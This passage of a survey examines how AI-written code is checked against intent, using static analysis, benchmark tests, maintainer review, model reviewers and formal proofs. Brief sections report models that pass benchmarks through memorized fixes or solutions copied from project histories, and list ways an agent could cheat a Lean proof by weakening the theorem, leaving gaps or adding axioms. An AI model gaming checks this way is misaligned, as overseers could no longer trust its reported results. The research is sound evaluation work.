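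| Declare every setting that the code reads | Developers of a repository-wide checker | Some projects declare settings elsewhere |
| Return −1 if the input isn't a JSON object | The project's own programmers | No tool knows the rule until they record it |

General rules take the least work because one team can write them for everyone. Linters, which search code for suspicious patterns, and static analysers, which also follow possible paths through it, come with many such rules. Chong and colleagues ran the static analyser from Clang, a C compiler, on GPT-4o's patches and the developers' own versions. It reported 159 problems in GPT-4o's patches, including invalid type conversions and possible uses of null pointers, and 61 in the developers' versions. A team that rejected every patch with a warning would therefore have rejected code that these projects had accepted.

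Rules about a particular library are harder to find. Zhuo and colleagues note that formal rules for APIs are often incomplete, and that some tools instead infer rules from existing programs, treating the most common usage as correct. This works badly for functions that few programs use, and the most common usage may be wrong.

Mothukuri and Parizi's tool uses the same idea to look for missing access controls. If at least 90 percent of a group of four or more related web addresses require the same login check, the tool reports any other address in the group that can change or delete data without that check. Nobody has to write the rule down, but this search found nothing in either the generated changes or the 43 public projects. Mothukuri and Parizi point out that most of the public projects apply login checks to the whole application, which leaves no pattern for the tool to detect.

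A team can also write its rules in plain English for the agent to read. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one set of such rules, found that automatic checks worked where a written instruction had not. Both need maintenance, because newer models did not make some of the mistakes that had prompted rules, and instructions went out of date as the files around them changed. The case study recommends recording which model prompted each rule and setting a date to retest it.

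For the jansson function that counts elements, a repository-wide tool could infer from how other files use the result that −1 signals an error. But when the function is new, there may be no other code that uses it, and the only description given to the models specified returning 0.

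## Tests and model reviewers as checks on intent

A test that passed the new jansson function something other than a JSON object and expected −1 would have recorded the missing rule. Running code also avoids the main weakness of comparing text. The palindrome function with `==` in place of `!=` looks almost identical to the original, but it fails a single test with `"ab"`, which the correct one-line version passes.

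A set of tests can be too weak, too strict, or both. It is too weak if a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing on some other input. It is too strict if it rejects a program that does everything the requester wants, perhaps because a test uses an input that never occurs or checks a detail that doesn't matter.

### EvalPlus and the missing inputs

HumanEval's tests turned out to be too weak for many tasks. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a function that should return the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer amounts to this:

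```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The first line of the body produces the right answer, but the second converts it to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed the error because small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a whole number n goes into slot n mod 8 if that slot is free. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore stay in order, but 8 goes into slot 0, so given `[6, 8, 1]` as both arguments, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`. The description specifies a sorted result, so this is a coding error rather than a misreading of the request, but tests that miss such an error can also miss a misreading.

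Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 new inputs for each task.
2. The software picks an input and changes it according to its type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, removes or repeats part of a string, or removes, repeats or alters an item in a list.
3. If the new input breaks the function's input contract, the software discards it. The contract is a precondition written as code, such as `assert n > 0`. Valid inputs join the pool, and the process repeats until there are about 1,000 more.
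4. The reference solution and the model's program run on every input, and any difference in output counts as a failure.

The contracts keep invalid inputs from making the larger test suite too strict. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. They also suggest adding the contracts to the prompt, which would make the hidden constraints explicit.

The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6 by their count. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2 to 63.4 percent, and two open-weight models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on these short functions. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two HumanEval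 tasks.

The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues looked for a small selection of the new tests that would lower GPT-4's score almost as much as the full set. When they added tests until they covered the same branches of the reference solutions as the full set, the score fell only to 86.0 percent. It fell to 78.7 percent when they added tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, with an average of about 14 tests per task. Branch coverage is a common measure of test quality, but it depends only on which parts of the existing code run, so it can't show that a different program lacks a condition it needs.

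Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own solutions, which they rewrote. One solution checks dates with a line like this:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the line rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests had exposed the error.

Adding test inputs can't settle what an unclear description means, and may not even show that it is unclear. For MBPP task 294, the changes in step 2 can turn `['a', 3, 5]` into `['a', 4, 5]` but not into `['a', 3, 4.5]`, because they preserve the type of each number. The tests can't distinguish the two readings unless one of the starting inputs contains a decimal.

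### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

Coding agents mostly change existing projects, where the tests are harder to assess. SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers have resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch must then pass hidden tests from the developers' fix, including some that failed before the fix and others that already passed.

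OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. The screening removed 68.3 percent of them, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. The developers rated whether each issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-form comment, so the screening was much better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too weak.

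Many of the remaining tests were too weak. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed.

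To look for errors that no existing test covers, they built PatchDiff, which compares each patch with the developers' version:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It selects up to ten of these functions.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches and the surrounding code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
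3. If a test fails with both patches, the model tries to repair it.
4. The software runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found different behaviour in 29.6 percent of the accepted patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

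| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject and which the hidden tests didn't cover.

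The patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't judge are closer to the problem of intent. One involves the plotting library Matplotlib, where users couldn't save certain figures to a file because of the canvas, the object that displays a figure on screen. The agent's patch leaves a reloaded figure without a canvas, while the developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour, so both patches are permitted readings of it, and only the developers could say whether the difference matters.

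Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0 percent of accepted patches are definitely wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 30 percent. It could be higher still, since GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025 and probably missed some differences.

The agents were more likely to add unwanted behaviour than to leave something out. Extra changes explained the difference in 27.3 percent of the inspected patches and missing changes in only 5.2 percent. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of an addition. Some additions handled special cases that the developers had left alone. These may be sensible precautions or unwanted changes.

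*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that generates harder tests for SWE-bench, puts the share of wrong patches higher, at one in five. Of the errors it found, 46 percent were wrong logic, 29 percent incomplete fixes, 13 percent confusions between types such as strings and integers, and 12 percent mistakes with boundary cases. Harder tests can be too strict, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

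### What maintainers would accept

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, know many requirements that the tests don't cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

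The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, but accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this rate to adjust the models' results. Even after the adjustment, about half of the model-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests would not have been merged. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests.

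Not all of these rejections are evidence of specification mismatch. The maintainers' reasons included failure to solve the issue, damage to other code, and poor code quality. A verbose patch that ignores the project's style can still behave as intended. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and counted those that were at least 80 percent of the way there. About 85 percent of the human patches were, but the models' scores on this measure were again roughly half of what the tests suggested. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be only a lack of finishing touches.

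The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. But the result shows that tests taken from one fix leave out much of what maintainers look for.

### Tests that require more than the description

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tests were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

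| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require an implementation detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | A function must be called `get_annotation` |
| The tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | `nthroot_mod` must handle more kinds of input |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The first example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of pylint draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user reported that it ignored type annotations. Given `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the diagram should show that `a` is a string. The developers' fix included a new helper function, and their test file begins by importing it:

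```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A model could write a patch that produces correct diagrams but names its helper `read_type_hint`, or uses no helper. The test file's import would then fail before any tests ran, and the benchmark would count the patch as a failure. The helper name the tests expect is a usage constraint, but the only caller the model could have broken here is a test file it never sees.

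The second example is SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the root 0. This is a bug, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. A patch that adds the missing root fully satisfies the description.

The developers' fix resolved three issues, but the description comes from only one of them. The fix also made the function work when p is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. For example, x² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15 if x is 2, 7, 8 or 13. The tests cover all three issues, so models often fixed the bug in the description correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

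The SymPy developers wanted `nthroot_mod` to handle composite numbers, so a patch that only adds the root 0 does less than they intended, although the description is at fault. In the pylint case, by contrast, the person who reported the issue probably didn't care what the helper was called. OpenAI first described the SymPy kind of flaw as "wide tests" and later as "underspecified prompts". Both names fit, because either removing tests or adding to the description could fix the task.

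The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model struggled with them, where unfair tests are most likely. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

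### Remembering the hidden constraint

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the original fix in training. The tests for one task from Django, a web framework, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

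OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly about the benchmark to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the change to a rule for checking usernames, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

Memory therefore gives a model an advantage on the tests that check hidden constraints. A high score could mean that the model is good at inferring what developers want, or that it remembers what they did. Remembering doesn't help a user with a new project. *DevIntent*'s hidden tests could have the same problem, because their rules come from the original HumanEval+ descriptions.

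Overly strict tests can also favour a weaker model that reads a request more literally. Sharifloo and colleagues tested six models on the 148 hard tasks in BigCodeBench. Llama 3.3 70B failed 101 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109, although Llama had failed many more tasks than Claude on the other benchmarks. In one networking task, Claude followed convention and skipped the two addresses that a network reserves for special purposes. Llama checked every address, as the description literally requested, and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many tasks combined vague descriptions with overly specific tests, so some failures came from reasonable assumptions that didn't match the benchmark's.

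### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an independent audit of 100 of those tasks, carried out with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the required feature. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users had to be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests still supplied an email address, so a program that continued to require one could pass.

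Another test requires the wrong answer. The software flipt has an operator that should return true if a value isn't in a list. The developers first implemented it the wrong way round, and the benchmark includes their tests from that time. One test checks whether 3 is absent from `[5, 3.14159, 4]` and expects `false`, so any model that implements the operator correctly will fail it.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which confirmed 200 as broken. Five software engineers per task reviewed the same set and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent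 of the whole benchmark is broken because tests are too strict or too weak, or because descriptions are incomplete or misleading.

Models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3 percent. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had taken solutions from the projects' own histories.

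The audit probably missed many weak tests. The filter relied partly on models' failures, which are a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. *SWE-ABS*, which searches for weak tests directly, strengthened the tests for 64.7 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it tried.

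### Asking a model to review the code

Users without good tests could ask a model to write some, but *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) cites evidence that models tend to write tests that confirm what the code already does, even if the code is wrong. The alternative is to have a model judge the code against the task description.

Yang and colleagues, in *CODE-DITING*, compared four ways to prompt such a reviewing model:

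- ask directly whether the code is correct
- ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- ask for a score based on a stated criterion
- have the model summarise what the code does, then compare the summary with the description

General models such as GPT-4o were sensitive to the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which was specially trained to reason, worked well with simpler prompts but needed much more computing power.

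Simple accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reviewer. In one of Yang and colleagues' three test sets, 75 percent of the programs were correct, so a reviewer that accepted everything would be 75 percent accurate. They therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of correct programs that the reviewer accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

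### Rejecting correct code

Reviewing models often reject correct programs. For *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), Jin and Chen gave three models the descriptions and reference solutions from HumanEval and two other benchmarks, and asked whether the code met the requirements. The answer should have been yes every time. The table shows how often each model answered yes for HumanEval.

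| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| Verdict and explanation | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Verdict, explanation and corrected code | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| List the requirements, then check each one | 72.0% | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Describe the required and actual behaviour, then compare them | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

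GPT-4o rejected almost nine out of ten correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction. Jin and Chen attribute this to the model assuming that, if it is asked for corrections, there must be something to correct. The last two prompts don't ask for a fix, and have the model work out what the description requires before it looks for faults. They helped in most cases. On MBPP, listing the requirements lowered the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 63.7 to 48.3 percent.

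The experiment included no wrong programs, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent. The better prompts may have made the models more accurate or simply more lenient.

Some of the rejections may also have been right. Liu and colleagues had found defects in 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions, though this is far too few to explain GPT-4o's results. MBPP's descriptions often leave out part of what the reference solution does. A reviewer that reads "maximum value" in task 294 and sees code that ignores decimals has good reason to object. Jin and Chen count such a rejection as a mistake, although the reviewer has found a real gap between the description and the code.

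Human reviewers can be just as strict. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32 percent of patches that their own projects had already merged. But they were deciding whether to accept a change, which requires more than checking that the code meets its description.

### Misleading names

Uninformative or misleading names, which made models worse at code search, can also affect a reviewer's verdict. Shen and colleagues asked models whether code matched a short description. GPT-4o mini was right 88.3 percent of the time with the original names, 79.7 percent with neutral ones such as `var0`, and 67.9 percent with names from an unrelated program. Most of the added errors were rejections of code that matched. The model recognised 77 percent of true matches with the original names and 39 percent with the misleading ones.

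Misleading names can also make a reviewer accept the wrong description. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 99 to 76 percent when it had to choose between the correct description and the description of the program the names came from. Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted 18 percent of mismatched descriptions when the names were misleading, and none with the original names. For the same reason, a reviewer could accept a wrong program with a reassuring name, such as a `remove_duplicates` that handles repeats the wrong way.

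Irrelevant code mattered less. Adding a block that did nothing reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78.3 to 64.0 percent, but the other three models each lost less than one percentage point. All four models are several generations old, so newer ones may also be less sensitive to names.

### Judging results instead of code

Tambon and Papadakis avoid the influence of names by hiding the code from the reviewer. Their tool, TRAILS, works in four steps:

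1. A model reads the description and lists different situations that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and the software runs the program on them.
3. A reviewing model sees the description, one input and the program's output, and judges whether the output is right. It repeats this for every input.
4. The software accepts the program if the share of outputs judged right reaches a threshold, which worked best at 80 percent.

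In one example, two players take turns in a coin game. The description implies that Alice should win, but the program outputs "Bob". A reviewer that read the code followed its logic and accepted the answer. When given only the description, the input and the output, the reviewer identified the error.

TRAILS did better than a step-by-step review of the code with all three open-weight models and on both collections of contest problems. Qwen3-Coder 30B's MCC rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on one collection and from 0.19 to 0.25 on the harder one. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Tambon and Papadakis chose the threshold on the same data. TRAILS also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens.

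TRAILS can miss faults that make a program crash. When an input causes a crash, TRAILS can't determine whether the input or the program is at fault, so it discards the input if repairs fail. One faulty program called itself endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS never evaluated those inputs and accepted the program.

### Newer reviewers

The strongest evidence that reviewing models have improved comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Its agents could run tests, read nearby files and look up a project's conventions, which helped them distinguish gaps that a careful programmer could fill from gaps that nobody could. They confirmed 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249, and they identified the same kinds of problem in 74 percent of cases. OpenAI says better models have made this kind of inspection practical. But the agents had an easier job than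 judging new code from a description alone, because a filter had already flagged the tasks, the reference solution was available and a researcher made the final decision.

The direct measurements of how often model reviewers reject correct code come from weaker models. Jin and Chen tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Tambon and Papadakis chose mid-sized open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of the rejection rate for the best models of late 2026.

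Even a better reviewer can't recover a constraint that is missing from everything it can read. In MBPP task 294, for example, the reviewer should accept 4.5 as a maximum. A requester who wanted only integers could quickly correct that, which is why some tools ask users to approve tests.

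## Formal specifications and proofs

If a requester uses a language with an exact meaning to state that only integers count, a program verifier can check the code against that rule for every allowed input. Tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. But neither a proof nor a reviewing model can recover a constraint that nobody wrote down.

### From runtime assertions to proofs

Lahiri orders formal specifications from partial to complete. Tests are at the partial end, since each one specifies the result for a single input. Code contracts come next. These are preconditions and postconditions written in an ordinary programming language such as Python. The program checks them as it runs, so they catch an error only when an input triggers it.

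Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean go further, because their contracts can refer to infinitely many values and a proof can cover all of them. Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT solver, as Liquid Haskell does, and the programmer supplies hints. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof as explicit steps, and Lean's kernel checks each one.

The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages and are detailed enough to generate the code. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which uses models to translate written descriptions of network data formats into such a language. A verified compiler then produces the C or Rust code that reads the data. The system has covered 20 standard formats.

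Hoare's notation {P} C {Q}, with a precondition P and a postcondition Q, leaves open whether the program C finishes. A complete proof shows that it does:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then C finishes and Q(x, C(x)) holds.

The statement doesn't mention the task description or the requester, and it holds only if the proof has no gaps. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways an agent could cheat, such as weakening the theorem, leaving part of the proof blank or adding a convenient axiom. The paper's system therefore freezes the theorem before the proof search begins and rejects any proof with a blank or an unapproved axiom.

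### Two specifications for MBPP task 294

In Dafny, a contract for MBPP task 294, the maximum of a mixed list, could look like this:

```dafny
datatype Value = Whole(n: int) | Decimal(x: real) | Text(s: string)

function Size(v: Value): real
  requires !v.Text?
{ if v.Whole? then v.n as real else v.x }

method Maximum(values: seq<Value>) returns (m: Value)
  requires exists v :: v in values && Counts(v)
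  ensures m in values && Counts(m)
  ensures forall v :: v in values && Counts(v) ==> Size(v) <= Size(m)
```

The word `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The expression `v.Text?` is true if `v` is text, and `==>` means "implies". The list must contain at least one value that counts. The result must be one of those values, and none of the others may be larger. The contract still needs a definition of what counts, and there are two candidates:

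```dafny
predicate Counts(v: Value) { v.Whole? }                // only integers
predicate Counts(v: Value) { v.Whole? || v.Decimal? }  // any number
```

For `['a', 3, 4.5]`, the first definition allows only 3 and the second only 4.5.

Now suppose a program goes through the list and keeps the largest value that counts in `m`. The proof that it meets the contract has three steps:

1. At the start, the program hasn't examined anything, so it can't have missed a value that counts.
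2. At each value, the program replaces `m` if the new value counts and is either the first to do so or larger than `m`. Afterwards, `m` is again the largest counted value so far.
3. At the end, the program has examined the whole list. The precondition guarantees that at least one value counts, so `m` satisfies both postconditions.

The same program and proof work whether or not decimals count, so a user who sees only the word "verified" can't tell which definition the code implements.

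Writing the contract raises questions that are easy to miss in the English description. The `Value` type cannot represent `True` or `False`, so its author has to decide whether they can occur. The list `['a', 4.5]` satisfies the precondition only if decimals count, so if only integers count, the contract allows the program to do anything with that list.

### When a specification is too strict or too weak

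A postcondition, like a set of tests, is too strict if it rejects a result the requester would accept, and too weak if it accepts one the requester would reject.

Preconditions work the other way round. In an example from *VERINA*, a function removes the element at position k from an array, and the correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. An array of five elements has positions 0 to 4. If the precondition is k < size − 1, it excludes position 4, so the code may do anything when a caller asks it to remove the last element, and the specification as a whole is too weak. If the precondition is k < size + 1, it includes position 5, where there is nothing to remove. A correct program can then fail, so the specification is too strict. (Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict, whereas *VERINA* uses the same word for one that isn't too weak.)

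Lahiri measures both faults with a set T of tests, each consisting of an input i and a correct output o. The method doesn't need any code for the task:

1. Check the specification S on every pair (i, o) in T. If it rejects one, it is too strict.
2. Change each correct output o into a wrong one, o′.
3. Compute the share of altered pairs (i, o′) that S rejects. A low share means that S is too weak.

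Lahiri applies this to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. With different names, it amounts to this:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |common| ==> common[p] != common[q]
```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, and the second rules out repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it doesn't require the result to include any of the common elements. A method whose whole body is `common := [];` satisfies both lines for any two arrays, because an empty list has no elements that could break either rule. Replacing `==>` in the first line with `<==>` ("if and only if") corrects the specification.

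Suppose the arrays are `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, so the expected result is `[2, 3]`. The table applies the method to five altered outputs.

| Altered output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3, 4]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[2]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 2]` | Accepts | Accepts |

The original specification rejects two of the five altered outputs, and the corrected one rejects four. Whether `[3, 2]` is wrong depends on whether the requester cares about order. If they don't, the corrected specification rejects every wrong output. Several outputs can be right for the same input, so Lahiri reports the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject them all.

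Formal specifications can easily leave small gaps. For a requester who wants every repeated value removed entirely, Lahiri gives a postcondition for `remove_duplicates`: every value in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every value that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, this postcondition correctly rejects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but it accepts `[1, 1, 3, 4]` as well as the correct result, `[1, 3, 4]`. Requiring the result to equal `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` would close the gap, but that expression is the reference solution.

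The method depends on the tests and on how closely the altered outputs resemble real mistakes. For MBPP task 294, both definitions of `Counts` get the same score unless a test's largest number is a decimal, and the requester would have to supply the right answer for that test.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che et al., 2026) proposes a measure that needs no tests. The verifier first proves that the code meets the specification. It then tries to prove the converse, that any result the specification allows is the one the code returns. If a function for the larger of two numbers `a` and `b` has only the postcondition `max >= a`, the second proof fails because the specification allows any number that is at least `a`. The measure penalises a specification that deliberately allows several answers, and it can't detect a misreading that the code and the specification share. To catch such misreadings, Zeng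 and colleagues translate the specification back into plain language for the user to confirm.

### How well models write specifications

Models could already write some useful postconditions in 2024. Lahiri cites a study from that year in which postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real errors from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers rules by observing a program as it runs, had missed some of these bugs. Its rules can only describe what the program does, whereas a model can also use the description of what the program should do.

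*VERINA* (2025) measured code, specifications and proofs separately, using 189 small tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks in one attempt. It wrote specifications that were neither too strict nor too weak for 52.3 percent, and completed the proof for 4.9 percent. *VERINA* rewrote short or ambiguous task descriptions to make them clear, so these tasks were easier to specify than ordinary requests.

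Proof scores have since reached the maximum. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, which runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5, had resolved all 189 tasks. "Resolved" includes refutations, which are proofs that the benchmark's code doesn't meet its specification. They also list an earlier result from the company Harmonic, whose system resolved 183 tasks but proved the code correct in only 160. The other 23 must have been refutations, although the code and specifications had passed all of *VERINA*'s tests. None of these newer results measures how well models write specifications.

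*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests model-written specifications by running them. For each of 2,494 programming exercises, a model reads the description and writes two Python functions, one to check the input and one to check the result. The benchmark runs these functions on an average of 218 cases per exercise, including valid and invalid inputs, correct results, and wrong results from faulty programs. A second part uses the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, where the specification must accept the developers' repaired code and reject the original. The table shows the percentage of specifications that handled every case correctly.

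| Model | Exercises: accepts all valid cases | Exercises: rejects all invalid cases | Exercises: both | Projects: accepts all valid cases | Projects: rejects all invalid cases | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |

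The specifications were more often too weak than too strict on the exercises, but more often too strict on real projects. One project specification rejected an ordinary decimal number because the model had left decimals out of its list of types the function could return. Missing imports and undefined names caused a third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on projects, so some of the low scores have little to do with understanding intent.

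Wrong limits on types and input ranges accounted for 48 percent of the failed cases on exercises for GPT-5-mini and 54 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, the only two models the researchers analysed this way. Both categories correspond to hidden constraints. The exercise site's own checker labelled inputs as valid or invalid, so a model could also lose points for a limit that the site enforces but the description omits.

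Under this scoring, a specification fails if it gets even one of 218 cases wrong. GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted an average of 88.5 percent of valid cases and rejected 95.5 percent of invalid ones. Imperfect specifications can still help a model choose among its own programs. When Qwen3-32B ranked ten candidate programs by how well they met a specification it had written, its top choice was correct 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for a random choice.

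One generated specification for a SWE-bench issue shows how a model can fit a rule too closely to an example. A user had reported that the mathematics library SymPy raised an error for one equation instead of returning a set of solutions. The model's postcondition requires the right behaviour only for that equation, so it doesn't detect the same error when another equation triggers it.

### Errors in expert specifications

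*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that newer models do much better on small tasks. The paper audits CLEVER, a benchmark that adapts 161 HumanEval tasks to Lean. To pass its specification test, a model must write a specification and prove that it is equivalent to a human-written reference. Claude Opus 4.6 agents with Lean's tools did this for only 67 tasks over three rounds of attempts. But the agents judged that at least one of their specifications was a valid reading of the description for 159 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements.

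The gap came mainly from the references. The audit found 80 that were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 of these, the author made a mistake in expressing the rule in Lean. The rest had errors of meaning, most often because the author misread the description (21 cases). The most common mistake in Lean was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, if P is "the list isn't empty" and Q is "the result is in the list", then "P and Q" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification.

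The models often wrote code and proved it correct against a faulty reference specification. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 34 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 33. Trying to prove the code correct revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. Most of the others were discovered only when the agents compared two specifications for the same task.

### Specifications that follow the code

The agents in the CLEVER audit wrote specifications before they wrote code. But people often want to verify a program that already exists, and a model that reads the program before writing the specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

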